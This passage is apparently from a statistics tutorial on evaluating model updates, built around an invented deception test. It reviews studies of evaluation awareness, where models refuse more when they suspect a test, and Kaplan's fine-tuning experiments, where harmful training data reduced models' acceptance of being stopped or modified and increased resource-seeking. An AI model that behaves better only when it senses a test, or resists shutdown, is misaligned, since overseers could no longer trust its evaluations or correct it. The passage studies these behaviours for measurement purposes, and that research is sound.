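A correlation near zero could mean that two quantities are unrelated or that the measurements are too noisy to tell. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang had to separate these explanations in *The Illusion of Robustness* (July 2026). They put about 10,000 tokens of nonsense words before benchmark questions and measured how each of eight models' accuracy changed on each question. Average accuracy usually changed little. GPT-5.4's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by 2.1 points overall, but it fell by about 26 points, after allowing for noise, on the worst-affected tenth of questions.

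They then asked whether the same questions changed for different models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' per-question changes was 0.00, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.02.

To check that noise hadn't hidden a real relationship, they measured the *split-half reliability* of the changes, whereas Cacioli had measured that of the scores. Each model had answered every question 20 times with the extra text and 20 times without. On MMLU-Pro, the changes computed from two random halves of these answers correlated at 0.60 to 0.87.

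An estimate from half the answers is noisier than one from all of them, and a standard formula corrects for the difference. If the split-half correlation is $r$, the reliability of the full set is $2r/(1+r)$, so 0.60 becomes 0.75. A true correlation of 0.30 between the two models would therefore have produced an observed correlation of at least 0.22. The observed correlation of zero is good evidence that the models do poorly on different questions.

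The evidence on some of the other benchmarks is weaker than the paper suggests when it describes their reliabilities as comparable. The lowest split-half value, on GPQA (a set of difficult science questions), was 0.22, which corresponds to a reliability of only 0.36.

Within one model, different kinds of irrelevant text affected some of the same questions on MMLU-Pro. The changes in accuracy on each question had an average correlation of 0.37 between kinds of text. Each change is measured by subtracting the model's accuracy without the text, so if the same 20 answers provided that baseline each time, their noise would raise the correlation. The noise probably explains only a small part of it, because it would also raise the correlation between the changes from 10 tokens and from 10,000 tokens of text, which was just 0.08 in the same model.

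The equivalent of Zhang and colleagues' design for the deception test is to collect many replies from both versions and report the split-half reliability of the paired difference beside any correlation that uses it. If that reliability is near zero, a correlation near zero is very weak evidence that the two quantities are unrelated.

### Two measures on the same replies

Safety teams often record whether a model's reply, or the reasoning before it, mentions that the prompt might be a test. If the model behaves better in those cases, the test may make it look safer than it is in ordinary use.

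In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) sampled 500 replies from the model Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful requests, chosen because they often led it to mention being tested. The model refused in 35% of the replies that did not mention a test, 80% of those that described the user as testing its safety limits, and 43% of those that described a test of its abilities. A single correlation between mentioning a test and refusing would have combined the last two groups.

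Some prompts produce both more mentions and more refusals, which explains part of the link. Weighting each prompt equally shrinks the gap between the 80% group and the replies without a mention from 45 to 35 points. A better comparison uses only replies to the same prompt.

Even if mentioning a test correlates with refusal within a single prompt, the mention may not cause the refusal. To test this, Zhuang and Aranguri inserted sentences about being tested into reasoning that had not mentioned a test, then sampled new continuations. They report that 10 of 11 sentences shifted behaviour in the direction they expected. But the paper's results and discussion sections contradict each other about which kind of sentence made the model comply more, so the experiment is better evidence that such sentences affect behaviour than of the direction in which each kind shifts it.

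Other findings are mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) contrasts Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that mentioning a test had little causal effect on benchmark behaviour, with Aranguri and Bloom, who found that it raised refusals in the model Kimi K2.5. Counting mentions may also miss the effect altogether. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that a model may behave more safely because of what it learned about evaluations in training, even when it doesn't mention a test.

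An evaluator comparing two versions should compute this kind of correlation separately for each. If the new version's replies mention tests more often and, for unrelated reasons, are less often deceptive, pooling all 1,000 replies creates a correlation that exists in neither version.

#### When one judge scores both measures

If one judge decides both whether a reply mentions a test and whether it is deceptive, its answer to one question can affect its answer to the other. Psychologists call this a *halo effect*. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) looked for it in 12 judges that scored several traits of student essays. High correlations between trait scores are weak evidence of this effect, because good essays tend to be good in several ways. The study therefore removed what a measurement model predicted for each essay. What was left of the trait scores still had an average correlation of 0.26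 (range 0.15 to 0.49). This remaining correlation was almost zero for one set of human raters, but about as high for another set as for the average judge.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has the judge assess one criterion at a time to limit such effects. Using a different judge for each measure also helps, but the benefit is limited. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine judges had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to only about two independent judges.

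Two scores from one reply are also affected by the same random variation in that run, so their errors can be correlated. Li and Ni found that the errors of their two difficulty scores correlated at 0.28 when both came from the same training run. In a simulation, an error correlation of 0.3 raised the estimated correlation by 0.15. An evaluator can avoid this by taking one score from the first run and the other from the second. The correlation then shows whether the same prompts bring out both features, but not whether the features occur together in one reply.

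A judge's labels and a person's labels are also two measures on the same replies, and one overall correlation can make the judge look better than it is. In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared the two on a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Overall, the agreement coefficient between the judge and the human majority was 0.72, slightly higher than the 0.70 among the humans themselves. On the 58% of items where all the humans agreed, the judge's coefficient was 0.83. The humans' own agreement is perfect on those items because the items were selected that way, so the gap of 0.17 exaggerates the difference between judge and humans, but the judge still labelled 11% of them differently from the humans. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting clear and disputed items separately.

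### Did the change depend on the prompt?

Suppose that, before either version ran, people had rated 100 of the 500 deception prompts as test-like, meaning a reader would probably guess the prompts came from an evaluation. These ratings, like the rest of the data, are invented.

| Prompts | Number | Only old version flagged | Only new version flagged | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-like | 100 | 9 | 1 | −8.0 |
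| Other | 400 | 5 | 8 | +0.75 |
| All | 500 | 14 | 9 | −1.0 |

The gap between the two groups' differences is −8.75 points. The groups' standard errors, 3.07 and 0.90 points, combine to give a standard error of 3.2 for the gap, so its interval runs from about −15.0 to −2.5. All of the improvement in the overall average came from test-like prompts. On the other prompts, which are presumably closer to ordinary use, the interval for the difference is −1.0 to +2.5 points, so there is no sign that the new version deceives less.

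The correlation between the paired difference and the test-like rating is −0.16, which makes the same result look negligible. The two are linked by

$$r = \text{gap} \times \frac{SD_{\text{property}}}{SD_{\text{difference}}} = -0.0875 \times \frac{0.40}{0.214} = -0.16.$$

The correlation is small because the paired difference is zero on 477 of the 500 prompts. Even if all 14 prompts flagged only for the old version had been test-like, and none of the 9 flagged only for the new version, the correlation would have been only −0.30. For a yes-or-no property, the gap in points is easier to interpret and should come first.

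Fisher's exact test on the discordant examples compares the 9-to-1 split with the 5-to-8 split and gives p = 0.03. This result depends on very few examples. If one of the 9 prompts had been flagged for the new version instead of the old, the p-value would be 0.09.

Judge errors could easily have that much influence. With the error rates assumed earlier, about 10 of the 14 flags that only the old version received would be false. If the judge were especially likely to wrongly flag the old version's replies to test-like prompts, the pattern could appear even if deception had not changed. Someone should read those ten pairs of replies before drawing conclusions from them.

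The p-value also assumes that the evaluator chose this one property in advance. If the evaluator had tried 20 properties and kept the one with the strongest correlation, the p-value would need a correction for multiple tests.

### Intervals and p-values for a correlation

The bootstrap for a correlation resamples whole rows, so each prompt's two scores stay with its property. The permutation test instead shuffles the property among the prompts to break the link between the property and the scores.

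```
d = new score - old score, for each example
observed = correlation(d, property)

bootstrap: repeat 10,000 times
    rows = draw n example numbers from 1..n, with replacement
    store correlation(d[rows], property[rows])
interval = 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the stored values

permutation: repeat 10,000 times
    shuffled = property values in random order
    store correlation(d, shuffled)
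p = (1 + number of stored values at least as far
     from zero as observed) / 10,001
```

For the test-like prompts, the bootstrap interval is roughly −0.27 to −0.06. The same procedure works for the correlation between versions if the two scores replace `d` and `property`. For a noise-corrected correlation, each redraw must also recompute the reliabilities from all the runs of the prompts drawn.

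The permutation test gives a p-value below 0.001 here, far smaller than the 0.03 from Fisher's test, because the two test different hypotheses. Shuffling the ratings among all 500 prompts tests whether the ratings are related to the paired differences in any way. Test-like prompts have much more churn than the others (10% against 3.25%), which alone can produce a small p-value, even if the changes favor the same version in both groups. Shuffling the ratings only among the 23 discordant prompts removes the effect of churn and is equivalent to Fisher's test. Another solution is to keep all the prompts but divide the gap by its own standard error in every shuffle. In this example, 0.03 is the safer figure to report.

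Both procedures assume that the prompts are independent. If the 500 prompts were 100 scenarios, each worded five ways, the five versions of a scenario would normally share a rating, so the 100 test-like prompts would come from only 20 scenarios. The bootstrap should then redraw scenarios, and the permutation test should shuffle ratings among scenarios. If the paired differences within a scenario correlated at 0.5, the interval for the gap would widen to about −19.6 to +2.1 points and include zero.

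### Correlations created by the analysis

Regression to the mean produces a negative correlation between the paired difference and the old version's score, because the old score is part of the difference. The correlation therefore cannot by itself show that the new version improved most where the old one was worst. In the deception test it is −0.66, but comparing the old version with its own re-run gives −0.55, although nothing has changed. Using separate runs of the old version for the score and for the difference again avoids this problem.

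Zhang and colleagues applied the same principle to test whether the models changed most on questions where they had been uncertain. When they used the same answers to measure uncertainty and change, the correlation between uncertainty and squared change was 0.66. When they used separate answers for each, it fell to 0.21. Noise limited that second figure to at most about 0.43, so the relationship is real but much weaker than it first appeared. Uncertainty was almost useless for predicting whether the answers to a question would get better or worse.

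A property taken from the new version's own reply raises a different problem, because the update may have changed that property too. Suppose deception fell most on prompts where the new version mentioned being tested. The update may have changed how often the model mentions tests. The judge also scores the same reply that contains the mention, and may trust the reply more because of it. The correlation can show where deception fell, but not that mentioning a test caused the fall.

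*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) tested whether longer reasoning harms models on questions where the probabilities are unknown. When the study assigned the amount of reasoning, more reasoning made the answers worse. When it used the number of steps the models actually wrote, longer reasoning went with better answers. The study bases its causal claim on the assigned length, because how much a model writes may depend on the question and on how well the answer is going.

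If the prompts are rated before either version runs, the replies can't influence the ratings. This still doesn't prove that looking like a test affects the paired difference, because test-like prompts might also be longer, more technical or more explicit about the rules. To test this, the evaluator could write each prompt in two forms that differ only in how much they resemble a test, run both versions on both forms, and check whether the paired difference changes between forms.

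## When the average and the examples disagree

In the invented deception test, the average difference is −1.0 point with an interval from −2.9 to +0.9, but on the prompts that look like tests the flag rate fell by 8 points. Both results come from the same 23 discordant examples and don't contradict each other. The conclusions they support together depend on how large a change each analysis could have detected.

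The table lists the possible combinations. An association here is a relation between the paired difference and a property of the prompts, such as topic or length. An interval counts as narrow if it lies inside a margin the evaluator fixed in advance.

| Interval for the average difference | Association | What the results support | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, around zero | None found | Any change in the average is too small to matter | Opposite changes that follow a property nobody recorded, and changes under other settings |
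| Wide, includes zero | None found | Very little | No change, or any change inside the interval |
| Includes zero | Found | A possible change on some prompts | Whether the cause is offsetting changes, a judge artefact or chance |
| Excludes zero | None found | A change in the average | Whether it affects all prompts alike or follows a property that nobody measured well |

A narrow interval with no association is the most reassuring result, but it covers only the prompts, settings and properties that the evaluator examined. The result would look the same if two kinds of prompt changed in opposite directions and the evaluator hadn't recorded which prompts were of which kind. Comparing the churn with that of a re-run can help detect this, because opposite changes raise churn even when they cancel in the average.

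When the interval is wide, failing to find an association adds almost no information. The correlation depends on the same few discordant examples as the average, so a test too small to estimate the average precisely is usually too small to estimate the correlation.

When the average clearly changes but the per-example differences aren't associated with prompt type, the change may affect every type. The lack of association isn't evidence against the average change, since adding a constant to every score leaves every correlation unchanged. But a change in the judge's false positive rate could produce the same pattern, because most replies on every topic are clean and could be wrongly flagged. Someone should read a sample of flagged replies from both versions before crediting the update with the change.

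### The fall on test-like prompts

The deception test has an interval that includes zero and an apparent association, so there are three explanations to consider.

One reason the average and the examples can disagree is that changes on different prompts offset each other. The 100 test-like prompts contribute −1.6 points to the average and the other 400 contribute +0.6, for a total of −1.0. But the rise on the other 400 could easily be zero, in which case they would only have diluted the fall, and the average would be −1.6. A change of that size is still much smaller than the 2.7 points the test can reliably detect, so a real fall of 8 points on a fifth of the prompts could fail to show clearly in the average.

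A judge artefact is also possible, if the old version's false flags fell mostly on test-like prompts.

The third explanation is chance. Fisher's exact test gave p = 0.03 for the contrast between test-like and other prompts, which is the right figure if the evaluator had planned to examine only that property. Suppose the evaluator had tried ten properties, such as topic, length and politeness, and reported the one with the smallest p-value. The *Bonferroni correction* multiplies the p-value by the number of tests:

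$$10 \times 0.03 = 0.3.$$

If none of the ten properties mattered and the tests were independent, the chance of finding at least one result as significant as this one (p ≤ 0.03) would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%. Bonferroni's figure is slightly higher because it holds even if the tests are not independent.

After this correction, a property needs a p-value of 0.005 or less to pass at the 5% level. Given the totals of 14 old-only and 9 new-only flags, the test-like property would have passed only if all ten discordant test-like prompts had favoured the new version, and only nine did.

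The *Holm–Bonferroni method* is less strict than Bonferroni but gives the same guarantee, at most a 5% chance of any false finding. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The threshold for the smallest p-value is the same as Bonferroni's, so the method doesn't help here.

Both methods can be too cautious when the properties overlap, as length and technical detail often do. A shuffle test can account for the overlap. The evaluator repeatedly shuffles which version received the flag, keeping each discordant prompt's ten properties together, and each time recomputes all ten p-values and records the smallest. The corrected p-value is the share of shuffles in which the smallest p-value is 0.03 or less.

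None of these methods works unless the evaluator knows how many properties they tried. Someone who reads the discordant replies and notices that many of the prompts look like tests has also informally checked tone, subject, length and much else. Choosing the line between "test-like" and "other" after seeing the results adds more uncounted comparisons.

### Significant in one group, not in the other

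On test-like prompts, the interval for the difference runs from −14.0 to −2.0 and excludes zero. On the other prompts, it runs from −1.0 to +2.5 and includes zero. Finding that only one interval excludes zero does not by itself show that the update affected the groups differently.

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern explained in 2006 why a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another don't show that the groups differ. In their example, one study estimates an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first result is significant and the second is far from it. But the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of 14, so the two results are compatible. A group's result can also fall short of significance just because the group has fewer examples.

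It is also a mistake to conclude that two groups don't differ because neither change is significant. If one group changes by −3 points and the other by +3, each with a standard error of 1.8, neither change is significant, but the 6-point difference between them is, because its standard error is about 2.5.

The evaluator therefore has to test the gap directly. In the deception test, the gap is −8.75 points, with an interval from −15.0 to −2.5, so the groups appear to differ. This test addresses Gelman and Stern's objection, but it doesn't correct for the evaluator having searched for the property.

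### Testing the pattern on new prompts

The best remedy is to choose one hypothesis and then test it on a fresh set of prompts. For the deception test, the hypothesis is that the new version's flag rate fell more on test-like prompts than on others. Before collecting the prompts, the evaluator also decides how many to use, how raters will judge which ones are test-like, and which statistical test to run. Because there is only one test, its p-value needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

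Generating new replies to the old 500 prompts would be a weaker check. It would test whether the pattern came from chance variation in the replies, but not whether it depended on which 100 test-like prompts happened to be in the set.

If churn within each group stays the same, about 130 new prompts of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 8.75 points. But that gap is probably an overestimate, because a search tends to pick out patterns that chance has exaggerated. Planning for half the gap is safer and takes about 520 prompts of each kind. New prompts alone can't rule out a judge artefact, since the same judge would probably repeat its mistakes on them, so people should label some of the new replies too.

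Researchers should not select the new prompts by how the models respond to them, because such selection can create an effect. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem. The team's first tests for unsanctioned behaviour, in which a model acts against what people intend, usually found none, so they had to adjust the scenarios. Suppose a researcher keeps adjusting a scenario in which the model faces replacement until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour. Some of that fall is regression to the mean, because the researcher tuned only the scenario with the threat. To limit the problem, the team tried their adjustments on randomly drawn combinations of scenario features and on randomly chosen models. For the deception test, a similar precaution is to finish editing both kinds of prompt before running either version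 of the model on them.

### Kaplan's experiments with harmful training data

Kaplan's study, from October 2026, has real examples of most of the combinations in the table. To find out what his test could detect, he made models worse by known amounts. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no separate reasoning phase, on 6,000 medical questions with answers. In each training set, a chosen share of the answers, which he calls the *dose*, was subtly harmful, and the rest were correct. He compared each model with one trained only on correct answers to the same questions, so that the difference would reflect the harmful content and not fine-tuning itself.

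Every model answered the same prompts twice, and a judge labelled each answer as aligned or not. One group of prompts tested whether the model declines resources, access or influence beyond what its task needs (self-interest). A second tested whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and a third whether it refuses harmful requests. Each difference is a change in the share of aligned answers, so a negative value means the behaviour tested got worse.

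As a null test, he compared the two samples from each model. Across 40 model configurations and three groups of prompts, 3 of the 120 intervals excluded zero, while about 6 would be expected to by chance. His intervals are therefore wide enough to account for run-to-run noise.

#### A change that the overall score missed

In Kaplan's preliminary run over seven dimensions, the Qwen model trained only on harmful answers scored 2.6 points lower overall, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4. Self-interest fell by about 18 points, and acceptance of being stopped or modified fell by about 16, though the second drop was borderline.

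This is closer to dilution by the other prompts than to offsetting by gains on them. Each dimension had roughly 25 of the 282 prompts, so these two falls alone would lower the overall score by about 3 points, enough to explain the 2.6-point drop without any improvement elsewhere.

Testing seven dimensions gives seven chances of a false finding. The interval for self-interest ran from a fall of about 7 points to a fall of about 30, which corresponds to a p-value of roughly 0.002, or 0.016 after a Bonferroni correction for seven tests. The borderline result would not have been significant after the same correction.

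Kaplan wrote new questions for both dimensions. On these, self-interest fell by 12.1 points (−16.5 to −7.9), which confirmed the finding, though the effect was about two thirds of its original size. Acceptance of being stopped or modified fell by less than 3 points, which he treats as only suggestive. He had expected the effects to shrink somewhat because he had picked these dimensions for their large effects.

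#### The same model with reasoning on and off

At a dose of 75%, with reasoning on, the difference in self-interest between the fine-tuned model and its comparison model was −1.2 points (−3.2 to +1.4). The equivalence bound was 2.9 points, within the 5 points that Kaplan used as a reference for "no effect". With reasoning off, the same model scored 30.4 points below its comparison model (−39.7 to −21.2).

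With reasoning off, Qwen's self-interest fell by about 5 points at a dose of 25%, 15 at 50% and 43 at 100%. With reasoning on, Kaplan detected no change up to 75%, then a fall of 8.7 points at 90%. Llama's results were closer to Qwen's with reasoning off, falling 18.6 points at 75% and 30.6 at 100%. The narrow interval at 75% was therefore good evidence about Qwen's answers with reasoning on, but not about what training had done to the model.

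He also looked inside the models with a published method that finds a direction in a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that separates responses showing a trait from responses that don't. At a dose of 75%, Qwen's reading for power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its value at 100%. Self-interest with reasoning off had also fallen 71% of the way to its value at 100%.

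The close match is partly luck, since two training runs with different random seeds differed by 16% of the full shift. The readings also respond to harmless changes. Training on correct advice alone shifted the power-seeking reading about twice as much as adding harmful content did, but it did not make the model behave worse on self-interest. The readings alone can therefore show that a model has changed, but not that it has become more dangerous.

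A ceiling effect may explain part of why the difference is smaller with reasoning on than with it off, but not most of it. With reasoning on, the comparison model gave aligned answers 96.6% of the time, which leaves little room to see differences near the top. With reasoning off, the 75% dose multiplied the odds of a misaligned answer by about 5.3. The same increase in odds with reasoning on would have lowered the aligned rate by about 12 points, far outside the interval.

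The drop may still be larger than the measured 1.2 points. Kaplan discarded and retried any attempt in which the model ran out of tokens before answering, and the change seems to be larger when the reasoning is long. In a separate experiment, he cut reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, and the drop at 75% was 4.4 points. He also ran the models in the reasoning-on comparison on different server instances, which could shift results by up to 3 points. The interval does not account for this, so the true bound is looser than 2.9.

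Allowing only 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the fall at 75% from 20.9 to 4.7 points. Kaplan recommends testing reasoning models both ways, because operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money.

#### Undetected changes and missing associations

At a dose of 25% with reasoning off, the fall of 4.7 points had a 90% interval from −9.2 to +0.3. The interval includes zero, so this result alone doesn't establish a change. Two related results make a real change more likely. The falls were larger at higher doses, and harmful medical advice rose from 0% to 8% of the model's answers.

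Kaplan also checked whether the questions that looked most like tests changed most. The correlation between test-likeness and change was close to zero across the 30 self-interest questions, even though the average had clearly fallen. With 30 questions, an observed correlation of zero has an interval of about −0.36 to +0.36. His judges also rated the prompts 6 out of 7 for test-likeness on average, so the ratings may have varied too little to show a correlation. The near-zero correlation is therefore weak evidence that recognising a test made no difference.

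#### How far the results go

The study has a single author and covers two small models, and most doses had only one training run. In the main check of the judge, an AI assistant labelled 60 replies and Kaplan labelled 20 of them. Agreement was 96% where the reply took a clear position, but a sample this small could miss errors that affect one model more than another, and such errors would not cancel in the comparison. Kaplan calculated the equivalence bounds after the experiments.

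These weaknesses matter most for differences of a few points. A fall of 30 or 40 points that grows with the dose and appears in both models is hard to attribute to the judge. It is less certain how much reasoning can hide harmful training, especially in larger models.

### Refusals when a prompt mentions a test

A weaker case is Jonnalagadda's *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (2026), an unreviewed draft based on about 32,000 replies. It studies whether models refuse more often when a note tells them they are being evaluated and that safety researchers will review the reply. Each model answered the same prompts with and without the note, so the analysis is the same as for two versions of a model.

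In the first phase, none of eight models showed a detectable change in overall refusal rate. In the second phase, which used a mixed set of 200 prompts, the overall rates of six models changed by at most 1.5 points. Qwen3 refused 5.7 points more often on prompts that test alignment and 6.4 points less often on prompts that test ability, and the draft concludes that the two effects cancel in the average.

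The evidence for this offsetting is weak. The interval for the rise includes zero, and the fall comes from three prompts, out of about 47, that the model refused only when the note was absent. Jonnalagadda reports p = 0.046 for the fall, but an exact McNemar test on three discordant examples, all in the same direction, gives p = 0.25.

The draft corrects only some of its results for multiple tests. Its best-supported result is that all six models refused prompts written as evaluations more often than prompts from real use, by 7.5 to 13 points. Five of the six differences remain significant after a Holm–Bonferroni correction. However, the differences may reflect the subjects of the prompts rather than whether the models recognise a test.

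A third phase used only alignment prompts and tested each of the note's three statements separately on six models. None of the 18 results remains significant after correction. With the whole note, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 6.7 points less often (uncorrected p = 0.001) and Qwen3 refused 5.4 points more often (uncorrected p = 0.013). The Opus result remains significant after a Holm–Bonferroni correction across either the four models in the main plan or all six. The Qwen3 result remains significant across the four, where its threshold is 0.017, but not across all six, where its threshold is 0.010.

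Jonnalagadda could reply that both directions were predicted from the earlier phases, so the third phase was a confirmatory test rather than a search. This is a fair defence of treating the results as replications. But the predictions came partly from the first phase, which, as the draft acknowledges, included dozens of uncorrected comparisons.

The draft also treats Opus and Qwen3 as the two models that respond to the note and the other four as unaffected, which is the mistake Gelman and Stern describe. DeepSeek V3.2 refused 5.0 points more often with the note, almost the same as Qwen3's 5.4. Its interval (−1 to +12) includes zero, but it answered only 100 prompts, and Qwen3 answered 297. The 0.4-point gap between them has a standard error of about 4 points, so there is no evidence that they respond differently.

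One false lead in the study shows why it helps to retest a finding on fresh prompts. In the first sample, the note raised Qwen3's refusals on safety prompts by 22.2 points more when it also led the model to mention being tested than when it didn't (+1.4 to +42.9). Under an earlier definition of what counted as a mention, the interval included zero. Jonnalagadda then fixed the hypothesis and a decision rule and collected replies to 200 new safety prompts. The difference was −1.7 points (−17.5 to +13.9), and the draft reports the original finding as a false positive. A smaller effect remains possible, because the new interval extends to almost 14 points.

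### For and against exploratory analysis

Exploratory analysis means looking for patterns without a hypothesis fixed in advance. The argument for it is that an average can hide serious harm. Kaplan's overall score did not clearly reflect a fall of 12 points or more in one kind of behaviour. Planned tests also cover only harms that someone has already thought of. Correcting for many tests makes real harms harder to detect. With ten tests, the Bonferroni correction raises the minimum detectable difference from 2.8 to about 3.65 standard errors, so matching the original sensitivity takes about 70% more prompts.

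The objection to searching per-example results for patterns is that the search nearly always finds something. A team that tests 20 irrelevant properties after each update, at the 5% level and without correction, can expect about one false alarm per update. The team may then train the model to fix a problem that never existed. The fix will seem to work, because the chance pattern is unlikely to reappear in the next test.

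Much of the disagreement goes away if the search is used only to choose what to test next. Following up a false lead then takes a few hundred prompts, while a missed harm could affect many users, so it is reasonable to follow up even patterns that are not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A published claim that the new version deceives less on test-like prompts needs stronger evidence. In the deception test, p = 0.03 for a property found by searching is enough to justify testing a new set of prompts, but not to support such a claim.

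Another way to get both is to divide the prompts at random before looking at any results, explore one half, and test the best pattern on the other. This works for large test sets, but half of the deception test would contain only 11 or 12 discordant examples. That is too few for exploring or testing, so new prompts are better here.

Some findings warrant action before they are confirmed. If the new version falsely tells a user that it has checked a medicine for dangerous interactions, that reply is harmful whatever the p-value. The team can start fixing the problem at once, but it needs more data before saying that the update made such replies more common.

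## Writing up a result that points both ways

An evaluator could use results from the same 500 prompts to claim either that the update left deception unchanged or that it cut deception by a quarter. Readers can check either claim only if the report includes the figures behind it.

### What Miller's table leaves out

Miller suggests giving each comparison one row, with the difference, its standard error, the interval and the correlation. The table below uses his format, in percentage points. The first two rows are for his fictional models and the third is for the deception test. The last row is for the sparse case from the section on rare behaviour, with four flags for the old version and none for the new. All the numbers are invented.

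| Test | Model | Baseline | Difference (standard error) | 95% interval | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Galleon | Dreadnought | +2.5 (0.7) | +1.2 to +3.8 | 0.50 |
| HumanEval | Galleon | Dreadnought | −3.1 (2.1) | −7.2 to +1.0 | 0.64 |
| Deception | New | Old | −1.0 (1.0) | −2.9 to +0.9 | 0.32 |
| Deception, four flags against none | New | Old | −0.8 (0.4) | −1.6 to −0.02 | undefined |

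Miller notes that reports usually print the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead is significant, so this format is a clear improvement. But it doesn't show how large a difference each test could have detected, and this omission weakens his own reading of the example. He concludes that Galleon is better on MATH, that the other differences are indistinguishable from noise, and that a careful analyst would therefore reject the first impression that Dreadnought is the better model overall. With a standard error of 2.1 points, HumanEval would detect a 2.5-point gap like the one on MATH only about 22% of the time, and Dreadnought could be ahead on HumanEval by as much as 7 points.

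For rare behaviours, the table also doesn't show how few prompts decide the result. The last row depends on only four discordant examples, and the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.125, although the table makes the improvement look significant.

For judged scores, the table can't distinguish a change in the model's behaviour from a change in the judge's errors. A one-point drop in the judge's false positive rate could produce the same result in the deception row.

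### What to report

The next table adds the missing items. Its figures for the judge come from the calibration set of 250 old-version replies assumed earlier.

| Item | In the deception test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and clusters | 500 prompts, no clusters | The interval is too narrow if related prompts count as independent |
| Replies per prompt | One from each version, plus a second run of the old one | Without a re-run, readers can't tell how much churn to expect from an unchanged model |
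| Both rates | 4.0% (20 flags) and 3.0% (15 flags) | A fall of 1 point matters more from 4% than from 60% |
| Paired difference and interval | −1.0 point (−2.9 to +0.9) | The interval gives the range of changes that fit the data |
| Four cell counts | 6 both, 14 old only, 9 new only, 471 neither | Readers can redo the test with another method and see how few prompts decide it |
| Correlation between versions | 0.32 | It determines how much the pairing helped and helps in planning the next test |
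| Judge | Exact version and instructions; flagged 40 of 50 deceptive replies and 4 of 200 clean ones | A different judge, or different error rates, can look like a change in behaviour |
| Minimum detectable difference | 2.7 points | "No difference found" means little if the test could only detect large ones |
| Analyses fixed in advance | The average difference; the ten prompt properties were a search | A small p-value is weaker evidence when it comes from a search |

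The correlation is partly redundant when each version gives one yes-or-no reply per prompt, because readers can calculate it from the four counts. It is essential for graded scores and averaged replies, which have no such counts. It can also reveal mistakes. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) gives correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 for frontier models on popular tests. Rare flags can have lower correlations, but a value near zero for two versions of one model is a reason to check for misaligned rows.

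"Scored by Claude" or "scored by GPT" does not identify the judge precisely enough. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays an average of 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, on a scale of 0 to 1,000. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two years would have seen a large drop in scores even if its students wrote just as well.

The judge's error rates need intervals too. With 4 false flags among 200 clean replies, the interval for the false positive rate runs from about 0.8% to 5.0%. The upper end is higher than the old version's flag rate, so we can't rule out from these labels that nearly all of that version's flags are false.

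Fiedler adds that a report should state whether its scores are raw or corrected, whether both models share one set of human labels, and which kinds of randomness the interval covers. If the judge's error rates look bad, he recommends making a weaker claim rather than switching to whichever correction gives the most favourable estimate.

### The deception test written up three ways

Here are two misleading summaries of the invented results:

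> The update did not change how often the model deceives users (p = 0.40).

> Deception fell by a quarter after the update, with the largest improvement on prompts that resemble safety tests.

A sound version is longer:

> On 500 prompts, with one reply per version, the judge flagged 20 of the old version's replies as deceptive (4.0%) and 15 of the new version's (3.0%). The difference is −1.0 percentage point (95% interval −2.9 to +0.9). The test could reliably detect only changes of about 2.7 points or more, so this result does not show that the versions are equivalent. Fourteen prompts drew a flag only for the old version and 9 only for the new one, but two runs of the old version differed on 21 prompts, so most of these changes may be run-to-run variation. In an exploratory analysis of ten prompt properties, the flag rate fell by 8.0 points on the 100 prompts that raters had called test-like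 and rose by 0.75 points on the other 400. The p-value for this contrast is 0.03, or 0.3 after correction for ten tests, so it needs confirmation on new prompts. In a labelled sample of the old version's replies, the judge flagged 40 of 50 deceptive replies and 4 of 200 clean ones. Its error rates on the new version's replies are unknown, and a lower false positive rate there could explain the whole difference. The 95% interval does not include this uncertainty.

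The sound version replaces "did not change" with an interval and the minimum detectable difference. The p-value of 0.40 is correct, but readers can't tell from it that the data also fit a fall of nearly 3 points.

The number of flags did fall by a quarter, from 20 to 15, but the interval for the ratio includes both a rise and a fall. The headline "Fell by a quarter" also doesn't show that it depends on a net change of only five flags. The sound version gives the counts and both rates, so readers can work out the relative change and see how little data it comes from.

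The write-up refers to "replies the judge flagged as deceptive" rather than "deception", because many of the flags may be false. A claim about deception itself would need human labels for replies from both versions.

The second misleading summary presents the fall in flag rate on test-like prompts as good news. If the pattern is real, it may be a warning, because a model that behaves better only when a prompt looks like a test is no safer in ordinary use. The sound version includes the result for the other 400 prompts, where the flag rate did not fall. It also labels the analysis as exploratory and gives the number of properties the evaluator tried, because without that number readers would give p = 0.03 too much weight.

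The average comes first because the evaluator planned that comparison before seeing any results. If the planned comparison had been on the test-like prompts, that result should have come first, whichever way it turned out.

### How favourable wording gets in

Medical researchers have measured how often reports of inconclusive trials favour the treatment. In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010), Boutron and colleagues examined 616 trial reports published in December 2006 and found 72 with a clearly identified main outcome that was not statistically significant. They checked these for *spin*, meaning any reporting that, whatever the motive, highlights a benefit despite the non-significant main outcome or distracts readers from that outcome.

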